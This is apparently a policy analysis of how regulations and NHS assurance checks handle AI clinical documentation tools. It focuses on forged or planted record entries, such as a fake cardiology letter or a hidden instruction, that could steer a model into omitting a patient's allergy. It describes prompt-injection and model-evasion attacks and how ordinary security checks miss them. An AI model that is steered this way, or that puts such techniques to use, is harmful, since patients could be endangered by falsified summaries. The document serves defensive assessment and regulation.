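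The MHRA reasons that documentation can be useful for a decision without having a medical purpose, and gives the example of software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The comparison is fair to the tool's function, but people who attended a meeting can correct its minutes from memory, and nobody remembers the whole of a long patient record. The guidance relies on the clinician's review, and reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

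The technology trade association techUK was more positive. Its statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomes the clarity of the guidance.

Data protection law and NHS security checks apply whether or not a tool is a device. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells hospital boards that their organisations remain responsible for safe deployment. According to the letter, boards should make sure that users review the output, staff know how to report incidents, and someone checks whether new functions have changed a product's legal status. The letter's list of risks includes information quality and automation bias, but not manipulated entries.

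### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates medical AI under two laws. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) applies to software with a medical purpose, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties if the AI system is "high-risk". MDCG 2025-6 (2025) explains how the two laws fit together. It is non-binding guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed in June 2025.

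Under this guidance, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body (the EU's equivalent of an approved body) to assess it. Device law requires this assessment for classes IIa, IIb and III, but not for ordinary class I devices or devices that a hospital makes for its own use. The AI Act doesn't move a device into a higher class, so a manufacturer's description of its product largely determines whether the Act's robustness rules apply.

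More software falls in class IIa or higher in the EU than in Great Britain. Under the MDR's Rule 11, software is in class IIa or higher if it provides information that clinicians use to make diagnostic or treatment decisions. A tool in class I in Great Britain could therefore need assessment by a notified body in the EU and in Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the AI Act covers honest mistakes and attacks separately. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. The copied apixaban paragraph and the conflict between Mrs Hale's allergy list and her cardiologist's letter are both errors of this kind. Systems must also resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".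 Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

A forged clinic letter fits that last phrase well, even if it contains no instruction. The requirement about unauthorised third parties is harder to apply. A stranger who forges a letter is clearly one, but a doctor who alters a note to hide a mistake has permission to write in the record, and a patient who sends a misleading portal message is using the portal as the hospital intended. A manufacturer might also argue that a tool has no "vulnerability" if it relies on a letter that would have convinced a doctor. The duty to be resilient to errors might still cover these cases, but the wording leaves this unclear.

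Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, but this duty covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. It therefore appears not to apply when a model that stays the same after sale writes a wrong discharge summary, a doctor signs it, and the model or another fixed tool later reads it.

Machine learning research also commonly distinguishes mistakes from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) examines how well the legal terms match that research and finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions. Nolte and colleagues explain that a model can perform as expected on ordinary test data and still fail on altered examples. High accuracy on normal records therefore doesn't replace a separate test on altered ones. They intend their analysis to inform technical standards and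 benchmarks.

According to the MDCG, the AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk devices against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A manufacturer must therefore decide in advance what to measure and what result would be acceptable. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specifically require tests with manipulated entries. A manufacturer could test only typing errors and meet its own threshold without learning how its device responds to forged letters, although a notified body could challenge that choice.

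Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested and that users can expect, so hospitals should be able to see some of the results. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. This is the institute's interpretation of what would show compliance, not the wording of the Act.

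### When the EU rules will apply

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an article from the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the first formal amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product laws such as the MDR.

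Requirements for medical devices may be lighter by then. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 15, where device law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

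A separate proposal from December 2025, which is not yet law, would go further. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, explains that AI medical devices would remain within the AI Act but no longer have to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission could add specific requirements later. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal.

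Manufacturers support the change. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from their trade association MedTech Europe, argues that a maker of cancer detection software must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, and that a separate procedure for the AI would duplicate this work without adding a meaningful safety check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written against a similar amendment in March, argues that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk duties. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, also warned in December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. MedTech Europe and TÜV-Verband both have a commercial interest, since manufacturers pay for assessments and testing organisations sell them.

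The critics have the better argument on record content. The MDR requires manufacturers to consider information security, and a good assessor could take that to include forged entries. But the MDCG acknowledges that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". If the proposal passed without replacement rules, EU law would no longer explicitly require medical device manufacturers to guard against inputs designed to mislead a model.

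### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software in the United States. It usually reviews higher-risk devices itself before sale, while most devices in its lowest class are exempt from that review. As in Britain, how software is regulated depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do.

In the United States, however, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a device under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation. A tool that suggested an antibiotic from Mrs Hale's notes and displayed its reasons might therefore avoid device regulation there, although the same suggestion would make it a device in Great Britain. In guidance from January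 2026, the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

Showing the basis for a recommendation helps doctors catch only some manipulated entries. If a hidden instruction led the tool to recommend amoxicillin, a doctor might notice that no clinical reason supported it, but if the tool cited a forged specialist's letter, the reason would look sound.

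Section 524B of the same law requires manufacturers of device software that can connect to the internet to provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". In cybersecurity guidance from June 2025, the FDA recommends security tests that include malformed and unexpected inputs and attempts to break into the system. These tests could expose a scanned document that contains hidden text, but they could easily miss a persuasive entry, because it is neither malformed nor unexpected in a patient record.

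Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices is more specific and lists model evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to deceive a model, among the threats manufacturers should consider. It describes the general problem, as the EU's Article 15 does, but sets no pass mark. FDA guidance is not binding, and the agency revises it often, so manufacturers should check for later versions.

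### General duties or specified tests?

Supporters of general duties can point out that the tools differ greatly. A forged letter that changes the output of one product may never reach the model in another, because the two products select record entries differently. Attacks also change faster than laws. If a regulation prescribed particular test texts, developers could train their models to resist those texts and pass without making their products much safer. A duty to manage foreseeable risks can cover a new type of attack as soon as researchers describe it.

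A single legal pass mark would be harder still to justify. Participants in the MHRA workshop noted that an error about an allergy may carry a different risk from other errors in a summary, and that even a low error rate can affect many patients when a product is widely used. If a tool left out an important allergy from 0.1% of 500,000 summaries, 500 patients would be at risk, whereas the same error rate might be acceptable for misspelt street names.

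The European Parliament and Council gave the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. Requiring a detailed test that no one has written yet could delay the law further.

The main argument for specified tests is that a general duty lets manufacturers choose easy ones. Suppose one manufacturer tests its tool only with planted instructions and reports that it resisted 99% of them. Another tests with both planted instructions and persuasive entries, and reports 80% overall. The second tool may be at least as safe, but a hospital comparing the two figures would probably choose the first. The filter PromptGuard 2 would have looked perfect in the exam experiment if it had been judged only on planted instructions.

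Specified tests also help assessors and small manufacturers, who may not think of manipulated record entries. Even the MHRA's July guidance, which discusses the hazards of language models at some length, does not mention such entries.

A standard should probably specify the kinds of test and leave the exact texts and thresholds open. It could require manufacturers to test separately how their systems handle honest mistakes, planted instructions and persuasive entries, using complete records, and to publish the result for each. Assessors could keep their test texts private and replace them regularly. The three categories should stay useful much longer than any particular test text, although the general duty would still have to cover attacks that fit none of them. The EU wouldn't need a new law to do this, because Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement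 methods.

Standards under device law still wouldn't bind the maker of a tool that isn't a device. A hospital buying one would have to ask for the same tests in its contract. The NHS England letter supports this in general terms by advising boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

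## Do data protection and security checks cover what the record says?

Data protection and security checks mostly cover who can see or change patient information and how hard a system is to break into, not what the record says. If a forged letter arrives by post and a clerk files it correctly, the letter can pass nearly all of these checks and still cause a discharge summary to omit an allergy. Several of the checks allow a hospital to ask about this risk, but the ones NHS buyers rely on most do little to encourage it.

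### What "integrity" protects

Security specialists usually try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see it, availability means that staff can get it when they need it, and integrity means that nobody has changed or destroyed it without permission. A forged entry can still meet this definition of integrity, because information can be false even if nobody has changed it.

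The Security Rule of the US health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) has an integrity standard that requires hospitals to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration or destruction. The rule defines integrity as information not having been "altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". Hospitals must also consider using an electronic method to confirm that information is unchanged.

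One such method is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code. Suppose someone adds a passage to Mrs Hale's cardiology letter before it reaches the hospital, and the software calculates a hash when the clerk scans the letter. A month later the hash still matches, which shows that the file has not changed since it was scanned. The check cannot detect the forged passage, because it was added before the hash was calculated.

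A digital signature would work better here. If the cardiology department's system had signed the letter, the signature would no longer match once somebody added a passage in transit. But a signature can't help if the person who signs the letter also falsified it. It also can't help with the apixaban paragraph, which a junior doctor was authorised to paste into the notes and which the record system has stored unchanged.

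### One forged passage and nine checks

Suppose the passage added to Mrs Hale's letter is a persuasive entry saying that a specialist has ruled out her penicillin allergy. The clerk scans the letter as usual, the hospital may lawfully process it, and the tool then leaves the allergy out of the discharge summary. This is steering, because a doctor who had also seen the allergy list would have queried the letter before omitting the allergy.

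| Check | What it mainly asks | Would it catch the forged passage? |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, accuracy | Has the hospital taken reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate? | It might, if someone compares the letter or the draft with the allergy list |
| UK GDPR, security | Are there suitable measures against unauthorised access, loss and damage? | It would probably pass |
| DPIA | What could go wrong for patients, and what will the hospital do about it? | It might, if the authors think of record content |
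| DTAC form | Does the product meet the NHS's minimum standards? | It would pass the security questions, though the clinical safety documents might cover it |
| Data Security and Protection Toolkit | Does the organisation keep data secure? | It would probably pass |
| Penetration test | Can skilled testers break in? | It would pass a test of the usual scope, but a test that includes the model might catch it |
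| NHS ambient scribe guidance | Has the hospital assessed and monitored the product's risks? | It might, through an audit of drafts |
| UK AI cyber security code and the standard based on it | Has the developer prepared for attacks on AI? | It might, though a planted instruction is a more obvious target |
| HIPAA integrity standard (US) | Has anyone improperly altered or destroyed data? | It would pass |

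None of these checks would reliably catch the problem. Most of those rated "might" would catch it only if someone at the hospital or the supplier thought of it without being asked.

### Data protection law

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The letter and the draft are both personal data about Mrs Hale, so the duty applies to both. It is the broadest check in the table because it covers a wrong draft whether the cause was forgery, a tired doctor's mistake or fabrication by the model. But the law doesn't specify which steps are reasonable or explicitly require hospitals to test tools on altered records.

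A record can be accurate under data protection law even if some of its statements are false. The registrar's note that Mrs Hale had a pulmonary embolism was wrong, but it accurately records what the registrar thought on 10 November, and a later doctor may need it to understand why she had a scan. The usual remedy is to add a correction, not to delete the note. A fully compliant record will therefore contain many false statements, and a tool has to cope with them.

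Under the security duty in data protection law, organisations must have measures suited to the risk and regularly test that they work. The law mentions the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of processing systems, as well as the protection of the data itself. A lawyer could argue that a summary tool lacks integrity if anyone can change what it writes by posting a letter. That seems a fair reading, but a security manager working through the duty is more likely to think of encryption, passwords and backups.

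A DPIA (data protection impact assessment) offers the best opening. The law requires one before an organisation uses health data on a large scale. The assessment describes what will happen to the data, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. Those risks include physical harm, so an allergy that goes missing belongs in a DPIA as much as a stolen laptop does. A useful entry might read:

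A false or forged record entry could cause the draft to omit an allergy. To reduce this risk, software copies allergies directly from the allergy list, the doctor sees any conflicting entries before signing, and we test each new version on altered copies of records.

Whether a DPIA has such an entry depends on who writes it. The hospital is responsible for the assessment, but suppliers often provide a template. Concentric Health, which makes software for recording patients' consent, says in its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* that it does this. If the template covers only storage, access and legal basis, a busy information governance team may not add anything about the content of letters.

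If a DPIA identifies a high risk that the hospital can't reduce, the hospital must consult the data protection regulator before it starts using the tool. The other checks don't have this requirement.

### DTAC and the toolkit

NHS organisations use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form to check digital health products before buying them. The manufacturer completes the form and the buyer assesses the answers. According to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, it covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. A new version with a quarter fewer questions came out on 24 February 2026, and buyers were to stop using the old one from 6 April.

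Concentric has published its answers to the new form. The technical security section contains two items, a Cyber Essentials certificate and confirmation that the company has signed NHS England's cyber security charter for suppliers. The only question that mentions artificial intelligence asks whether the product is a medical device. Concentric's product manages consent forms and isn't an AI tool, so an AI supplier could face other questions. However, *DTAC V2* (Marsh, 2026) describes the changes section by section and mentions none about AI inputs.

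The security section is so short because a supplier that has Cyber Essentials and has signed the charter can skip the remaining questions, according to Marsh, who works for a compliance consultancy. In the earlier form, set out in NHS England's *Section C*, every supplier was asked for evidence of vulnerability, load and penetration testing, and whether an outside company had done it. The new rule saves suppliers from proving the same thing twice, but a buyer may no longer see the document most likely to show whether anyone has tested the model.

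Cyber Essentials covers basic protections such as firewalls, software updates and control of user accounts. NHS England's *Cyber security charter for suppliers to the NHS* has eight commitments, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and backups that nobody can alter. These are sensible defences against ransomware, which has shut down NHS services, but they offer no protection against the forged passage, and the backups would preserve it. Suppliers declare their own compliance with the charter. NHS England reviews these declarations before publishing them but does not independently verify them.

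The clinical safety section could cover the problem more easily, because it asks for the supplier's hazard log, a list of ways the product could harm patients. A good log would include an allergy omitted because of a false entry. But the form splits the work between reviewers, so the hazard could be missed. NHS England suggests that a clinical safety officer should assess the safety section and a cyber security manager or technical architect the security section. A forged letter has a security cause and a clinical effect, so the safety officer may assume that security colleagues have dealt with attackers, while those colleagues may regard a wrong discharge summary as a clinical matter.

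Buyers can close this gap without waiting for a new form. NHS England tells them not to write their own versions of the DTAC, but it allows supplementary requests on matters the form doesn't cover and says some types of product, such as ambient voice products, may need more. A hospital could ask for the results of tests with planted instructions and persuasive entries. A completed form doesn't make that request unnecessary, because the DTAC doesn't certify a product. techUK's *Event roundup* (2026) reports from a webinar with officials that it is an assessment framework and not a certificate or "badge".

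The Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT) is an online self-assessment that covers the organisation rather than the product. NHS bodies complete it, as do suppliers with access to NHS systems or patient data. Khozam argues in *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* that the DSPT's underlying standards date from 2016, before AI tools began to read records and write text for them. Since September 2024 the NHS has been moving to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), and version 4 has begun to include risks from AI.

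Khozam, a chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, says the toolkit covers whether the organisation kept the data safe, and the CAF covers whether the system withstood attack. Neither yet seems to cover whether the record steered the output. That is a fair account of the toolkit but may slightly understate the CAF's scope. An assessor who counted a forged letter as an attack could raise it under the CAF, though one who thinks of attacks as break-ins would have no reason to.

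### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a supplier or hospital pays security specialists to attack its system and report the weaknesses they find. The two sides first agree a scope, which lists what the testers may attack. The testers might then try to log in as someone else, open another patient's record or upload a file that crashes the software.

Whether such a test provides any evidence about record content depends largely on its scope. T-Pro (2025), which sells an AI scribe to the NHS, says that an accredited company tests its product every year, and that the test covers "API endpoints and application infrastructure", meaning the servers and the connections through which other software sends and receives data. Mrs Hale's letter would pass through those connections normally, so the testers could find every flaw in them without learning whether the model treats its contents as true.

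Security companies also sell tests of language models, usually as a separate service. These are more relevant than conventional security tests. In the AI scribe that HiddenLayer attacked, a conventional test might have found the flaw in the PDF service but would probably have missed that it could be reached through text.

Penetration testers tend to look for obvious failures, such as a leaked password or a forbidden action. A discharge summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy looks normal to a tester who doesn't know what it should have said, so the test needs a clinician or an answer prepared by one. A hospital commissioning a penetration test should therefore state in the scope which clinical facts the AI's output must still report correctly when someone has manipulated a record entry.

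### Guidance on scribes and the AI security code

Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, dated July 2026, mentions indirect prompt injection once, in its section on data and cyber security, as a way to extract a user's personal data from a language model. It doesn't say that the same technique can change a clinical note.

Elsewhere the guidance treats the user as the likely source of unexpected instructions. It warns that a clinician might ask, perhaps unintentionally, for something outside the product's purpose, and it requires suppliers to add safeguards against this. It also acknowledges that scribes may take in information from health records. But apart from a general question about where data comes from, its list of questions for clarifying what goes into a product covers only speech, such as the number of microphones and whether the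 software removes background noise, so a buyer could work through the list without finding out whether the tool reads scanned letters.

The parts on monitoring are the most useful for catching the forged passage. Hospitals should audit clinical documents, review incident reports and collect their own performance data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. An auditor who compared Mrs Hale's summary with her allergy list would notice the omission, but one who compared it only with the letter might conclude that the tool had worked well.

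The guidance accompanies a national registry of suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It doesn't endorse any of them, although the registry is easy to mistake for approval. It also warns that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims involving AI products, so a hospital that relied on the registry alone could have to pay for a problem nobody had examined. Trials may last up to four months and must not be used to avoid these requirements.

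The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, does deal with attacks on AI. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, the same year. The code includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under the code, developers should design systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, test them before release and monitor how they behave. They should also give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs.

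A developer who took the code seriously would test planted instructions, and a thorough one would also test persuasive entries. But the code is voluntary and doesn't specify which test to run or what result is required. It is also a poor fit for honest mistakes because it is about security. Copying forward Mrs Hale's apixaban plan was not an attack, and an outdated paragraph in a ward note is hardly an unexpected input.

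Buyers could also confuse the AI code with a government code of practice on software security, which covers matters such as secure design and maintenance. The eighth commitment in the NHS charter requires suppliers to follow the software code, not the AI code. A supplier could therefore sign the charter truthfully, hold Cyber Essentials and complete the toolkit without reading the AI code, which is the document that discusses prompt injection.

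### When steering reveals data

A manipulated entry could also make a tool disclose information it should withhold. Existing checks deal with this better because they were designed to prevent breaches of confidentiality.

Khozam describes how an AI summary could show a doctor information that the doctor isn't normally allowed to see. This can happen if the supplier gives its tool the access of a generic "clinician" instead of matching access to the person using it. It doesn't require an attacker, but a planted instruction that reaches a tool with such wide access can open a way into the rest of the record. Khozam recommends that the tool have exactly the same permissions as its user, and that suppliers demonstrate this before a hospital buys it.

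The remedy is strong because ordinary software can enforce it. If the record system blocks the model's access to a restricted psychiatric note, no wording in a scanned letter can make the model reveal it. David C passes on a stricter version of the rule, under which a model reading text from an outside party has no more privileges than that party. A tool following this rule could not send messages or open other patients' records while reading a letter from another hospital, because the letter's sender can't do those things either.

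Permissions do not prevent every improper disclosure, however. Suppose Mrs Hale's daughter told a nurse in confidence that her mother had been drinking, and the nurse recorded it. The doctor writing the discharge summary and the tool are both allowed to read that note. If a planted line led the tool to include it in a summary that goes home with Mrs Hale, the daughter's confidence would be broken even though the access controls had worked as intended. Worked examples taken from other patients' cases, as in the UCSF pipeline, carry a similar risk, because a check on access to Mrs Hale's own record would not protect those patients.

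The two kinds of harm also have different legal consequences. If a forged letter leads a tool to send Mrs Hale's history to a stranger, that is a personal data breach, and the hospital normally has 72 hours to report it to the regulator. If the same letter leads the tool to omit her allergy, the legal position is much less clear, because nobody has seen anything they shouldn't and the allergy list is intact.

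Investigators need to know what the model received to trace either kind of harm back to the letter. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. For a clinical tool, such a log is a second copy of large parts of many patients' records, and it could also be stolen. The hospital has to decide who can read it and how long to keep it. If the hospital deletes November's logs after 30 days and Mrs Hale has a reaction to penicillin in March, nobody will be able to establish what the tool read.

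Khozam proposes a label on each AI-written entry that states what generated it, when, and from which sources. This lighter measure would help with both problems. If someone later discovers that the cardiology letter was forged, the hospital could find every document that drew on it. Khozam also recommends connecting record systems so that clinicians no longer copy and paste letters from outside. This would make it easier to see where a letter came from, but it would not stop false statements from being passed along.

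### Which records a hospital may test with

A hospital has to run an AI tool on patient records to find out whether entries in them influence the tool's output. The fact that staff may use real records for treatment doesn't automatically make it lawful to use them for this testing. The NHS's *Deploying your digital technology* says that service evaluation does not count as direct care, and that any use of health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR and a condition under Article 9, which covers sensitive data.

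Patients' information is subject to a separate duty of confidentiality. Outside direct care, a hospital generally needs the patient's consent or specific legal approval to use information that identifies them. Local audit by the team treating a patient counts as direct care, so whether a check needs consent or approval can depend on who does it and why. It is probably audit if Mrs Hale's own doctors check her drafts against her notes to make sure her care is safe, but probably not if the supplier's engineers run hundreds of old records through two versions of the product. An information governance officer should decide whether the work counts as direct care before anyone copies a record.

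De-identified records reduce the problem but may not remove it. If a key links the records back to patients, data protection law still applies to anyone who could use it. Free text is especially hard to de-identify, because a letter might mention that the patient used to be the town's mayor. Removing too much information can also make a test unrealistic. A tool tested on records without timestamps, like those in the Imperial project, could fail on the apixaban paragraph for a reason that would not exist on the ward. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days is better, because it hides the real dates but preserves their order and the gaps between them.

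Synthetic records describe people who don't exist, as Mrs Hale's does. Data protection law doesn't apply to them unless software generated them from real records and reproduced enough detail to identify someone. A hospital can share them with a supplier, reuse them after every update and add any content it wants to test. Their weakness is that they are tidier than real records, so they are a fair test only if they include the same clutter, such as copied paragraphs, conflicting lists and crookedly scanned letters. A reasonable compromise is to run most tests on synthetic records and repeat a few on de-identified real ones to see whether the results hold.

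A hospital should plant test entries only in copies of records, in a system that no one uses for treatment. A false statement about penicillin in a live record could harm the patient before the test ended. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the contract and the DPIA also need to cover sending the copies there.

### What a certificate could promise

David C writes for the National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be. An inspector can read a program's code to check whether it sends commands and users' text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation to check. He calls the models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

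This is an expert judgment, not a proof. Zverev and colleagues, among others, are working on models that separate instructions from data more firmly. Even complete separation would not address persuasive entries, because the model is supposed to treat them as data, so on this point the outlook for clinical tools is worse than the article suggests.

A certificate that called a tool "secure against prompt injection" would therefore be misleading, but one that made narrower claims could still be useful. An independent tester could certify that a named version of a tool, with a named model, resisted a stated share of a stated set of attacks on a given date. The tester could separately certify what the tool cannot do even when an attack succeeds, such as open another patient's record or delete an item copied from the allergy list. The second claim would stay valid for longer because it depends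 on ordinary software that an inspector can examine.

NHS England is exploring a certification scheme for digital health products, but does not currently endorse one for the DTAC. If the new scheme only turned the current DTAC form into a certificate, a supplier with Cyber Essentials certification and a signed charter could get it even if no one had tested its tool with a forged letter.

David C also writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. A hospital might well accept that risk for a tool that only drafts Mrs Hale's summary, provided her allergies come straight from the allergy list and her doctor sees the conflicting entries. The risk would be much harder to accept for a tool that read the same letter and then prescribed the antibiotic.

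## How was the NHS discharge summary tool assured?

NHS England has published more about how its AI-assisted discharge summary tool handles patient data than about how accurate its drafts are. The main published documents do not report any test in which the tool was given a misleading record entry.

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust in London developed the tool with NHS England. It runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform (FDP), which the American company Palantir supplies to connect health service data. The trust has used the tool since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that the tool was in use at a second London trust by late April 2026, that Claude and ChatGPT models write the draft summaries, and that NHS England is the manufacturer.

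### What the tool reads and writes

The tool uses the patient's medical record at the trust and receives no confidential GP data, according to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*. The notice, last updated in August 2024, lists broad categories of data, such as symptoms, diagnoses and treatment, but not types of document. Mrs Hale's ward notes would clearly be included. Her cardiologist's scanned letter might be too, in which case a forged letter could reach the model.

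Professional bodies, patient organisations and regulators question NHS England about the platform in a Check and Challenge Group. In April 2026 the group asked for a diagram and a clear explanation of how patient data passes through the tool and its language models. The minutes of that meeting, NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), also record that the model drafts the narrative section of the summary, which doctors then review and edit. Doctors themselves write the account of medication changes, the summary of what staff told the patient in person, and the safety-netting advice, which covers what to do if symptoms return or get worse.

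Keeping these parts away from the model is a safeguard because a doctor would have to write any instruction to continue Mrs Hale's apixaban. Neither the copied paragraph nor a forged one could produce that instruction directly. But the narrative might still describe her as taking apixaban for a clot in her leg, and a doctor who had just read that could repeat it in the medication section. It is unclear from the minutes which section contains allergies.

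### Approvals and data handling

NHS England treats the tool as a Class I (lowest-risk) medical device. According to the April minutes, NHS England's own Regulatory Affairs team confirmed this position in January 2025 and discussed it with the MHRA. The minutes don't record any agreement from the MHRA. In September 2025 the programme team told the Check and Challenge Group that talks with the MHRA about classification were still going on.

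In July 2025 a separate governance group reviewed the tool's draft DPIA (data protection impact assessment). NHS England's *FDP Data Governance Group* (2025) records that members saw potential value in the tool but wanted the DPIA to describe the type of AI and the human review of its output in more detail. They also wanted it to say more about consultation with patients and GPs and to include additional risks. The minutes don't name those risks, so it is unclear whether they included false or forged entries. Too few members attended to approve anything, and the group left the decision to a later remote review. The trust began using the tool in August 2025.

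In November the programme said it would give the Check and Challenge Group the final DPIA and publish it with little removed except staff names, according to NHS England. In April 2026 the DPIA was still unfinished, and the programme said it could not finish it until the product reached its pilot stage. But the November minutes had described the tool as already in a pilot. The programme may just be using different labels, since it also has "incubator" sites, where it develops products before piloting them. The unfinished national DPIA doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because a draft had existed since at least July 2025 and the trust may have its own assessment. But doctors had been using the tool for about eight months by then, and the group still did not have the final version.

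The April minutes are clearer about how patients' data is handled. The tool uses commercially available models and doesn't train them on patient data. The models retain no patient information, and all processing takes place in a secure environment in the UK. According to the privacy notice, the trusts are legally responsible for the data and Palantir acts only on their instructions.

These protections cover confidentiality but don't address whether an entry can mislead the model. The models retain nothing, so anyone investigating a wrong draft would need a separate log of what the model received. The minutes contain no reference to one.

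Using patient data to develop the tool was more contentious. A member of the Check and Challenge Group argued that writing a discharge summary is direct care, but that using patients' data to develop, validate and revalidate software may not be. The member concluded that it was therefore difficult to rely on patients' implied consent. NHS England recorded this argument in October 2025. The privacy notice relies on implied consent for the care itself.

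### What the critics asked for

Doctors' organisations mainly wanted more evidence and tighter regulation. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), the minutes of a September meeting, records that a GP member was particularly concerned about the Class I status, and that the group warned of harm if a summary left out clinically relevant information. Members also discussed British Medical Association (BMA) policy, which called for clearly identifiable AI-generated records, explicit patient consent, and an identifier linked to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for reporting incidents.

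The programme replied that several validation steps reduced the risk of losing information and that doctors remained in charge of the summary. It was also exploring ways to trace the AI's contribution.

In March 2026 Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the Royal College of GPs (RCGP), asked for an independent safety evaluation before any wider rollout. She said the evaluation should show that such a tool is at least as safe and effective as the current process, include high-pressure settings, and be available in full. The BMA told Digital Health News that NHS England had promised human sign-off, but said it was still concerned about the speed of implementation.

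At the April meeting, the BMA's representative questioned whether general-purpose language models were suitable for this work, and whether the Class I status was still appropriate as regulation evolved. The Chelsea and Westminster team answered that clinicians had led the project from the start and were fully accountable through review and sign-off. This makes clinicians responsible for errors, but a doctor can still sign off a summary without noticing that an allergy is missing. On classification, the programme said that the tool complied with current law and regulatory advice.

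The regulatory position may have moved away from what the BMA wanted. If NHS England applied the reasoning in the MHRA's July guidance on voice products, the tool might no longer count as a medical device, and its Class I duties would lapse.

The office of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of confidential patient information, raised the risk that doctors would check drafts less carefully as they got used to the tool. The programme accepted this as a known risk and planned continued monitoring, audits of samples over time, and extra controls if review times or editing patterns suggested unsafe use. These measures could reveal a general decline in checking but would be less likely to reveal one manipulated entry, because the doctor might spend the usual time on that draft and make the usual number of edits.

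A representative of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, supported the programme. They argued that clinicians using AI tools outside a governed NHS environment posed the greater risk, and that the group should also consider the risks of not deploying the tool. This argument is persuasive on confidentiality, since a doctor with no approved tool might paste Mrs Hale's notes into a public chatbot, but a forged letter could mislead a governed tool as easily as an ungoverned one. The argument also doesn't provide the comparison the RCGP wanted with the way doctors write summaries now.

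### Accuracy on ordinary records

The April minutes contain the most favourable evidence on accuracy. The Chelsea and Westminster team reported that thorough audits after discharge, covering "each version of the discharge summary", had found no clinical safety issues. It also reported time savings of 30–40% and said a "rigorous clinical performance study" had found significant improvements in quality over current practice. The programme did not yet have quantitative data on patients' experience.

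The study does not appear to be public, and the minutes don't give the number of patients, the error rate or the definition of quality. Those details matter even when the result is good. If auditors check $n$ randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

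An audit that found no serious errors in 100 summaries would be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 3%, while finding none in 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%.

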